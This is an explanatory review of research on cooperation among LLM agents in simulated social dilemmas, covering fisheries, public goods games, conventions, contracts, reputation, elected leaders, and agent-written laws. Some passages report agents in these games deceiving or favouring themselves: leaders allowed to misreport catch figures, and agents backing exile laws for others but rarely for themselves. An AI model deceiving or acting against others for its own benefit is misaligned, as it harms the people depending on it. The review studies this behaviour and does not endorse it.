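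*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population of 512 users in which cooperative norms can pass from one generation to the next. Each user has an assistant that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and is instructed to act either collectively or selfishly. The models wrote 512 strategies for each instruction and game in advance, as computer code. In each generation, the assistants play in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares results with a random peer and is more likely to copy that peer's model and instruction if the peer earned more.

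The researchers used a public goods game, a commons game, and a collective-risk game in which everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0 percent) to the best (100 percent).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
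|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Commons | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half the population is collective, about one in sixteen random groups of four consists entirely of collective users. These groups earn a lot, and others copy their members. Nearly all random groups of 64 have a similar mixture of both types, and the selfish members of each group earn more than the rest.

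Besides group selection, the incentive to contribute differs. In the public goods game, the pot doubles regardless of group size, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4 but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. A contributor therefore loses almost twice as much in the larger group. The results also vary with how strongly earnings influence copying, although larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes under the other settings tested.

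Users in this simulation copy a model and an instruction, and the software then draws a new strategy from the fixed collection. Nobody passes on a norm in words or improves an inherited strategy. The results therefore concern which kinds of assistant would spread if people imitated high earners, not whether agents would develop better norms if they could revise them.

### Learning from successful neighbours

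Agents can also adopt norms from one another within a generation. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a fishery whose agents aren't told how their payoffs depend on their actions. They have to infer it from their catches and from what happens to others.

In each round, an agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, consumes a fixed amount, and may pay to punish someone. It also reads what a few others did and earned, and can imitate those who did better. At the end of the round, each agent proposes a norm in a short sentence, the group votes, and everyone sees the winning norm. Agents start with either an altruistic belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one about maximizing the catch. A run ends when the fish run out, when an agent starves, or after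 50 rounds.

Gupta and colleagues tested what sustained cooperation by removing the vote, the information about others' success, or both, in simulations with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

| What agents could use | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Vote on a norm, but no imitation | 27.1 |
| Imitation, but no vote | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Imitation alone added little, which makes sense in a fishery, where the agents doing best at any moment may be those taking too much. Groups that began selfish did particularly well with only the vote, lasting 38.2 rounds on average, and in some cases the vote worked better without imitation. Imitation helped more in some groups that began altruistic, presumably because their successful agents were better models to follow.

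A shared norm helped some models more than others. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, about half the average for the other two models.

Agents' starting beliefs affected outcomes less consistently than the choice of model did. Across seven models, starting with altruistic beliefs helped the larger models when the fish regrew slowly. When the fish regrew quickly, smaller models often lasted longer if they started selfish, because some altruistic groups caught so little that an agent starved. An inherited norm of restraint could therefore do harm in these cases if no agent revised it. DeepSeek-R1 did best with fast regrowth, often reaching the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds.

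### Conventions that cost nothing

Norms spread more easily when following them requires no sacrifice. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with a naming game, a pure coordination problem, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025. In each round, the software picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Agents remember their last five rounds but don't know that they belong to a larger group.

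Every group settled on a single letter. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models did so within about fifteen rounds per agent, and only groups running on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups favoured some letters even when individual agents did not. When Llama-3.1-70B agents could choose only Q or M, they picked each about half the time in their first round. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But after two mismatches, agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Small differences like this add up as agents meet, so testing one agent alone would not reveal which convention its group will adopt.

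Agreement may also depend on the agents being copies of one another. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game with twelve openly available models, and ten of them formed conventions in at least 90 percent of runs. In these runs, every agent saw the names in the same order. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. They were at least twice as fast as simple simulated agents with no preferences among the names. Bin Tareaf concludes that copies of a model agree quickly largely because they already favour the same names. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list for every agent from the start, so list order can't explain their results, but a shared preference for certain letters might.

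A few agents that never switch can overturn an established convention. Ashery and colleagues let groups settle on one of two letters and then added agents that always used the other. In experiments with people, about a quarter of the group has to be committed to a new convention before the rest switch. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on whether the group favoured the established letter anyway. When the established letter was the less favoured one, groups running on Llama-3.1-70B abandoned it without any committed agents. In Bin Tareaf's tests, seven models needed a committed minority of between 20 and 40 percent, and two kept their convention even against 40 percent.

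## Which rules and institutions restore cooperation?

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues' comparison of rules, enforceable contracts restored the most cooperation and reputation the least. Once agents had accepted a contract, they faced a simple choice, and the software carried out the payments at no cost to anyone. Institutions that agents run themselves have worked less consistently. Groups with a well-meaning leader sustained a fishery longer, even though the leader could not limit anyone's catch. Groups that wrote their own laws seem to have benefited only when there were enough fish to feed everyone.

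Researchers can also try to make models more cooperative through training or prompts, but that depends on whoever deploys each agent. When agents from different companies trade and negotiate on a platform, its designer may have little control over the agents' goals, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out, but can still choose the rules.

### Four mechanisms

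Each mechanism in *CoopEval* extends a one-shot game. Players can still defect, and no mechanism adds points to the game.

- Repetition: the same players meet again and see what everyone did in earlier rounds.
- Reputation: players meet new partners each round and see how those partners behaved before. The simpler version shows only the partner's own past rounds. The fuller version also shows what that partner's earlier partners had done, and so on back along the chain.
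- Mediation: players may let a third party choose for them. The mediator's plan is public and can depend on who else delegates.
- Contracts: players may agree to pay one another amounts that depend on what each of them does.

Each agent drafts a proposal for the mediator's plan or the contract, and then all of them vote for as many proposals as they like. The software picks the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random. Each agent then decides whether to delegate to the winning mediator, or whether to accept the winning contract.

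A small contract is enough to solve the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, where a lone defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. A lone defector now ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 point and a lone cooperator with 0 + 2 = 2:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
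| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so cooperation is the dominant action. Any payment t above 1 point has this effect, because defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − t, which is less than the 2 points from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector earns t, which is more than the 1 point from defecting. If both players cooperate, nobody pays anything.

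A mediator can solve the same game without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player earns 2 points by delegating and only 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects too. If the other player acts independently, delegating and defecting earn the same amount, which is 1 point if the other player defects and 3 if the other player cooperates. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better whenever the other player delegates.

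Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms allow the cooperative outcome as an equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if another round is likely enough. Their proofs all use versions of the grim trigger strategy described earlier. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. A player who expects the other to reject the contract and defect gains nothing by accepting it, and does best to defect too.

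The theorem is weaker for the versions the agents played. For repetition and reputation, the main proof covers players who can see the whole history, and for reputation it also needs the fuller record. The agents saw only the last three rounds. For short histories, and for the simpler form of reputation, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that nobody gains by defecting first if everyone believes the threat of retaliation. If someone did defect, the other players might not want to retaliate.

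### How six models played

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game, with instructions to maximise their own points. Under repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 80 percent, well above the 50 percent threshold derived earlier for this prisoner's dilemma. The software actually ran fifteen rounds every time and gave later ones less weight, so that match length didn't depend on luck. With three repeats of each match-up, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

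The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues give the overall scores on this scale, and the single-game scores are converted from their average payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
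| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Simpler reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80 percent of cases. Gemini 3 Flash defected almost all the time even when it had to answer without any reasoning, so defection in games played once is no longer limited to models that reason first. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train ordinary models on text written by reasoning models, but the instructions also called for defection.

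The ranking of the mechanisms depends on the game. Repetition did slightly better than contracts in the trust game but much worse in the public goods game. With three players, an agent can retaliate against a free-rider only by contributing less itself, which also hurts the third player. A contract can penalize only the free-rider.

Players may also share the gains unevenly even when the score is high. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games.

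### Why did mechanisms that work in theory differ so much?

Repetition doesn't solve the coordination problem described earlier, because each player still has to expect the others to cooperate. A good contract removes the need for that expectation. Once both players have accepted the example contract, cooperating is best even for a player who expects the other to defect.

Contracts and mediators can also benefit the whole group when only one agent drafts sensible terms, as long as the others recognise them as sensible. Repetition and reputation require every agent to play well, round after round. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

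Mediation did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often chose not to delegate. In some cases GPT-4o concluded that delegating was its best option but then chose partly at random in order to "stay unpredictable". However, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get these two weaker models to the better equilibrium of a stag hunt.

The agents used reputation badly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. An agent therefore gained little by building a good reputation. They defected against 80 to 100 percent of partners who had just defected. Because most models defected in at least half of their opening moves in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, many agents had a bad record from the start.

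Two further results suggest that the agents did not follow the logic of indirect reciprocity. Fuller records lowered cooperation, although in theory they help players tell justified punishment from free-riding. Cooperation under reputation also tended to rise when another round became less likely, even though a good reputation is then less useful. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble handling long histories. People may have a similar limitation, since earlier experiments found that people also often judge others by simple records.

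Enforcement is the other large difference. Agents in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had to pay to punish anyone. In *CoopEval*, the software collects every contract payment and carries out the mediator's plan automatically and at no charge. Real contracts need someone to establish who did what and to make the offender pay. The scores for contracts and mediation therefore show what models can do when enforcement is guaranteed. Repetition works without outside enforcement, which makes its score of 0.59 more impressive than its place in the table suggests.

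### What happens when successful models spread?

Users might switch to whichever model earns them the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, treating each model as one strategy. In this calculation, all six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average against the current mixture gain share, and the others lose it. The calculation uses the results of games that the models have already played, so no model changes its behaviour.

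| Mechanism | Equal shares | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models lose out. GPT-4o earns less than the others because they exploit it, so its share shrinks, and the few gains from cooperation disappear with it. With a mechanism, models that play badly or defect too often tend to lose out instead. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the equal mixture and the second-lowest at the end. (The calculation needs results for fixed match-ups, so it could not include reputation, where partners keep changing.)

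Tewolde and colleagues take the rise in cooperation as a sign that the mechanisms can withstand strong, selfish models. This holds only for the six models in the calculation, because replicator dynamics change the shares of existing models without adding new ones, such as a model built to exploit the others.

### Choosing partners by reputation

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports far more success with reputation. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents met in pairs. After each meeting, an agent described its partner's reputation in words and with a score from −1 to 1, and updated its view of its own standing. It could also gossip about the partner, and it decided whether to keep them for future rounds.

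The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme, and made investment deals in which one side could break its promise to share the returns. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| What agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
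| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little, perhaps because so little of it was a warning. In the energy-saving game, about 90 percent of it was positive.

The agents enforced this system themselves by dropping partners with bad reputations. This could explain much of the contrast with *CoopEval*, where the software assigned partners at random and an agent facing a known defector could only defect or be exploited. Defecting would also have damaged its own record. An agent that can leave a partner avoids both the exploitation and the damage to its record. But Ren and colleagues did not test reputations without partner choice, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

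The agents' personalities also differed from those in *CoopEval*. Ren and colleagues told some agents to care about the group and others to look after themselves. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies gossip among purely self-interested agents, criticizes the system for relying on these altruists. Altruists alone can't explain the results, because cooperation collapsed in the groups without reputations. The system may still need a few altruists to get started, since a reputation for cooperating is useful only if somebody rewards it.

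### Elected leaders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), eight agents shared a version of the GovSim fishery for six rounds. The fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 after each harvest. The agents could choose a leader but could not give that leader any power over their catches.

Before every harvest, four candidates each propose a plan for the lake, and the other four agents vote. The winner becomes leader, and its plan appears in every agent's instructions. Each agent still decides privately how much to catch, and nobody can punish an agent that ignores the plan. After the harvest, only the leader sees the full figures. It may misreport them, although rivals can challenge it in discussion and in the next election.

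The researchers gave the candidates different attitudes: altruistic candidates put the group first even at their own expense, prosocial ones want good results for the group, individualistic ones look after themselves, and competitive ones want to do better than the rest. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elections caught 55.4 percent more fish in total than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6 percent longer. They also caught 16.7 percent more than groups with a fixed leader and lasted about 35 percent longer.

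The average for fixed leaders hides large differences, as the results for GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful show:

| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived | Survived all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

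Groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better here than groups that held elections. They also caught more in total when the instructions permitted deception and when groups consisted of twenty GPT-4.1 agents. Elections mainly protect a group from being stuck with a bad leader. Voters usually chose prosocial or altruistic candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes.

The comparison with leaderless groups overstates the effect of voting. Half of the agents in an elected group are candidates, and some of them catch very little, which helps preserve the lake whoever wins. Groups with a single fixed leader better isolate the effect of leadership. The prosocial leader in the GPT-4o groups caught about 5 units per round, not far below the 6.25 that each agent could sustainably take from a full lake with average regrowth. Its restraint alone can't explain a rise in survival from 0 to 90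 percent, so the other agents must have taken less too.

Faulkner and colleagues' result fits the earlier evidence that agents hold back more when they share a sustainable numerical target, even if nobody enforces it.

### Sanctions by majority vote

A shared plan offers little protection against an agent that isn't trying to conserve the shared resource. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy outsider emptied a fishery within two or three rounds, and social pressure usually failed to stop it. Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation. This is much as the GPT-4o villagers described earlier talked their greedy newcomer into discussing a compromise.

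The groups' results improved 2.7 to 4.3 times across four families of models when a majority could vote to return an offender's catch to the lake at once and the software carried out the decision. Expelling the outsider or delaying the return of the fish worked less well. This makes sense in a fishery, because fish returned before the stock regrows can still multiply, whereas expulsion doesn't replace the fish already taken.

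In a 1992 experiment by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, people sharing a resource could pay to fine one another. In the dissertation *Behavior in Silico*, Dante reconstructed the experiment with language-model agents and reproduced its central results. Players in this design pay for enforcement themselves, which they don't have to do when software enforces the outcome of a vote.

### Agents that write their own laws

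In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write the rules. Five agents share a GovSim fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings leaves the game permanently, which Rehm counts as starvation.

In every round, an agent may propose a law as a short computer program. A law can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or exile a member. The software tests the program on a copy of the game and shows the voters a summary of its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the software enforces the law in every later round.

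Rehm ran each of eight models five times in each of three environments. In the first, the lake can supply 50 units per round, well above the 35 that five agents need. In the second, the supply shrinks until it averages exactly 35 over the game. In the third, it falls to 28, enough for four agents but not five. The table shows how many of the 40 runs in each environment reached the end without anyone starving, including runs in which the group exiled a member.

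| Environment | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 21 | 30 |
| No slack | 2 | 2 |
| Too little for five | 0 | 1 |

Even the improvement when fish were plentiful is uncertain. If laws had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5 percent of the time, or about 21 percent after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. Writing laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

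Agents proposed some laws that would have left fewer of them to feed. Across the three environments, 16.9 percent of proposals would have exiled someone named in the summary, but voters passed only 1.6 percent of these, compared with 35.4 percent of proposed catch limits. In seven of the eight models, agents were also less likely to support their own proposal if it turned out to remove them. Agents running on one Qwen model voted for their own exile laws 85 percent of the time when the law removed another agent and 3 percent when it removed them.

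Voters were much more willing to approve an exile clause that applied only in a later crisis than one that applied immediately. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed when its exile clause would take effect. When the clause applied immediately, so that the summary named the victim, 8 percent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 percent when it applied only in a later crisis. The gap remained when voters were shown the full program, although most of them described the exile clause correctly in their own words.

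Two changes helped in the harshest environment. With extended reasoning, 11 of 40 groups avoided starvation, all by removing members. With a starting reserve of 100 units that the agents could distribute by law, 11 groups also avoided starvation, and 10 of those kept all five agents.

Letting one agent enact laws without a vote helped less. Every proposed exile then took effect, yet only 6 of the 40 groups avoided starvation. Groups may have failed partly because they acted late. All 7 groups that first removed someone in the opening three rounds avoided starvation, compared with 1 of the 6 that first did so halfway through the game or later. These samples are very small, and groups organised enough to act early might have survived anyway.

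## Do the games measure response to incentives, ability, or the wording of the prompt?

The games measure all three, and a cooperation rate on its own can't separate them. An agent that contributes its share may have worked out that contributing is worthwhile, or it may split any target it sees into equal parts. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the incentives and check whether the agent's play changes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models and found that most hardly responded to the size of the risk. When there was no risk, telling the agents what to aim for had a much larger effect.

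### A target that is not always worth reaching

Huynh and colleagues used a collective-risk game, which researchers introduced in 2008 to study how groups respond to the threat of climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees all six contributions. Nobody gets these units back. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they did not contribute. Otherwise, they all lose those remaining units with probability p.

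An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 units per round. If everyone pays it, each player finishes with 20 units for certain. If nobody pays anything, each player expects 40(1 − p) units. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group when

20 > 40(1 − p), or p > 1/2.

Players who reach the target keep 20 units each. Players who pay nothing expect to keep 4 units at p = 0.9 and 36 at p = 0.1. At low risk, the group therefore gives up more by contributing than it can expect to gain, so contributing is not cooperation in the sense used so far.

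Even at high risk, contributing makes sense only if others do it too. A single player can add at most 40 units, which is too little to reach the target on its own, so if nobody else pays, that player should also pay nothing. If the other five each pay 20, a player who also pays 20 keeps 20 for certain, while a player who pays nothing keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Paying is then better on average when p is above one half. High risk turns the game into a coordination problem much like the stag hunt.

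At p = 0, players keep their savings whether or not they reach the target, so contributing makes a player poorer and helps nobody. Contributing is also pointless once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it. An agent that still contributes in these situations can't be acting out of caution or generosity.

### Five models at eleven levels of risk

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with one model from each of five companies, choosing models that a business might use to run many agents. In 550 of these games, six copies of one model played one another, with ten games per model at each of eleven risk levels. The table gives the average contribution per agent at three of those levels. The last two columns cover all eleven.

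| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | Reached target | Share of possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | – | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

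Every model except Grok paid about an equal share at every positive risk level. At zero risk, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still paid about as much as at other levels. By contrast, people responded to the risk in the 2008 experiment, where groups reached the target in half of the games at p = 0.9 and in none at p = 0.1.

Risk aversion could explain why contributions stayed flat once p was above zero. A player with a strong but not absurd dislike of risk might prefer 20 units for certain to a 90 percent chance of 40, and would then contribute even at p = 0.1. Risk aversion can't explain contributing at p = 0, where there is no risk. GPT-5.6 Luna did respond to whether there was any risk, but not to how large it was.

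The rate of reaching the target is a poor guide to how well the agents played. Gemini's and Grok's groups always reached the target of 120 units. Gemini's agents contributed almost exactly 2 units each per round, while Grok's groups reached the target in about the seventh round and each agent then contributed an average of 13 more units that weren't needed. Qwen's agents contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds, and then 95 percent of them contributed nothing in the last round. All 110 of their groups would have succeeded if each agent had contributed the same amount in the last round as in the one before.

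### What stating a goal changed

The standard prompt did not state a goal for the agent. It described the pool as a "climate account" and the loss as a "disaster", and stated that the group "must" reach the target. In one variant, Huynh and colleagues replaced this language with neutral terms such as "a shared account". In another, they kept the neutral terms and added an opening paragraph that included the statement "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows average contributions in these versions.

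| Model | Standard, p = 0 | Neutral, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At zero risk, neutral wording made little difference. Stating the goal nearly eliminated Claude's and Gemini's contributions and cut Qwen's by about three quarters, while Grok kept contributing. Even with the goal stated, most models did not match their contributions to the size of the risk, and Claude and Gemini still contributed a full share at p = 0.1. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk.

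The goal may not account for the whole effect, because the added paragraph also told agents that they were in a paid experiment with no right or wrong answers. Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing and did not test a prompt in which only the group's payoff mattered. At zero risk, a contribution lowers the group's payoff too. If agents also stopped contributing when told to care about the group, that would suggest they had lacked a clear goal, whether selfish or not.

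Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points and found that recent models almost always defected in games played once. That goal probably explains much of the contrast with the willing contributors here. The zero-risk condition is the closest comparison because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish action is best whatever the others do. In that condition, one added paragraph cut Claude's and Gemini's contributions from a full share to almost nothing. But the goal isn't enough to make every model act selfishly. Grok kept contributing, and GPT-4o often cooperated despite Tewolde and colleagues' instruction.

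The experiments also differ in other ways:

- At any positive risk, a payment can decide whether the group reaches its target, so a cautious but selfish agent may have reason to pay. It has no such reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once.
- Huynh and colleagues' agents played ten rounds with the same partners and saw everyone's contributions. Their standard prompt also hinted twice at an equal split.
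- In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues listed the payoff for each combination of actions, whereas agents in the collective-risk game had to work payoffs out from the rules.
- Tewolde and colleagues asked most models to reason step by step. Huynh and colleagues asked for the decision alone. This difference probably matters less, since Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected even without reasoning.

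The two experiments also used different models, even when the models came from the same company. Because Tewolde and colleagues stated the goal in every game, their results can't show how their models would have played without being told it.

Tewolde and colleagues' agents, however, cooperated widely under the same selfish instruction once they could sign enforceable contracts. Many models therefore do respond to incentives when the prompt states their goal and the rules change enough. They respond less well to changes in probability. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only one of the five models to respond to the level of risk roughly as it should, and it did so only when the goal was stated.

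### Correct answers and fixed partners

Models that contributed when it was unprofitable could often identify the better choice. In 150 of the games, Huynh and colleagues also asked one agent questions, and its answers did not affect play. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly, though the answers were numbers printed in the prompt. A harder question was whether the average payoff was higher from paying 2 units every round and reaching the target or from paying nothing and missing it. Claude was right every time, Gemini 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 percent.

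At p = 0.1, these three models almost always answered that paying nothing was better, but they still paid 20.1 units on average, almost the same as the 20.3 they paid at p = 0.9. Qwen answered at every risk level that paying nothing was better, but still paid 18 units. Similarly, Llama-3-70B could calculate a sustainable catch in GovSim but did not choose one.

Such a gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because the question was about average payoffs, and a cautious agent could answer it correctly and still prefer a certain 20 units. Huynh and colleagues did not ask the question at zero risk, where caution could not explain a gap.

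They also tested whether models adapt to their partners. In 1,000 games, a model played with five simple programs that always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or roughly copied the group. If the programs always pay 0, the group can't reach the target, and if they always pay 4, it reaches the target without the model's contribution. The model should pay nothing in either case, but no model did so consistently. Agents played exactly optimally in only 186 games, and in all of those the best choice was the equal share that most models tend to pay anyway.

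But the agents did not know that their partners were programs, and they could reasonably have paid for a few rounds to see how the others behaved. Their payments after the outcome was certain are better evidence. When the programs always paid 4 units, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna each contributed about 1 unit or less after the pool reached 120, while Qwen contributed 8 and Grok 16.

Three of the models therefore tracked the pool well enough to stop contributing, even though they did not respond to the size of the risk. In the games with partners who always contributed the same amount, partner type explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 percent, but would have explained half if an agent had always chosen the best response. These models therefore adjust to what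 others do far more than to the risk, though they do not follow a completely fixed rule.

### Copies and mixed groups

If six agents each contribute 2 units per round for ten rounds, they reach the target of 120 exactly, with no margin for error. Groups made up only of Gemini agents never missed the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually skipped its last contribution. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could make up for Qwen's missed contribution because they contributed more than they needed to.

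Partners can also change how much a model gives. GPT-5.6 Luna paid about 20 units when playing with copies of itself but 10.5 with five Grok agents, which gave so much that its own payments were less necessary. Self-play scores don't measure either effect.

The size of the simulated population can determine which model appears most successful. Huynh and colleagues calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six, all playing in one group, Qwen did best because an agent that pays less than its partners always earns more than they do. At p = 0.9, groups chosen by this process reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if every model was equally likely. In a population of thirty that met in random groups, Gemini did best at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

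### Arithmetic, wording and familiar games

A model that makes arithmetic errors can look greedy or generous. Huynh and colleagues did not show agents the running total, so by the last round an agent had to add up 54 earlier contributions. Some payments into a pool that had already reached 120, the full amount, may therefore be arithmetic errors. At least one model can manage the sum, since Claude's agents paid nothing in the last round 89 percent of the time when the pool was already full and only 12 percent of the time when it wasn't.

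Skipping the last payment often lowers Qwen's own expected payoff, even though it looks greedy. When Qwen plays with five programs that always pay 2, skipping leaves the pool at 118, 2 units short of the target. At p = 0.9, this saves Qwen 2 units but cuts its expected payoff from 20 to 2.2. In self-play, Qwen skipped the payment about as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it seems to respond to the round number rather than the pool. Printing the running total in the prompt would be an easy way to test whether Qwen skips the payment because it fails to track the total.

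Small changes in wording affected some models much more than others. When Huynh and colleagues deleted the two hints about an equal split, Qwen's groups went from never reaching the target to reaching it in all 30 games. But they contributed far too much, and their average payoff fell from 10.8 units to 5.2. The success rate alone would therefore make the change look like an improvement in Qwen's play. A more formal rewording of the same rules cut Grok's average contribution from 35 units to 21, while the other four models' average contributions changed by no more than 1 unit under either of two rewordings.

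Earlier experiments found larger framing effects. Llama-3-70B emptied the lake in GovSim but kept the shared house clean, and o1-mini free-rode less when a public good was described as a community project. Huynh and colleagues gave their agents no personas, but other researchers cast agents as fishermen, enemies, or altruistic and competitive leaders. An agent that follows such a description is partly showing that it can play a role, so cooperation between agents told to be altruistic is weak evidence of how the same model would behave without that instruction.

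A model may also defect in a prisoner's dilemma by recalling the textbook answer instead of working out the incentives. Neutral labels don't always prevent this, since Gemini 3 Flash recognised the game from its payoffs alone. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because it appears so often in training data.

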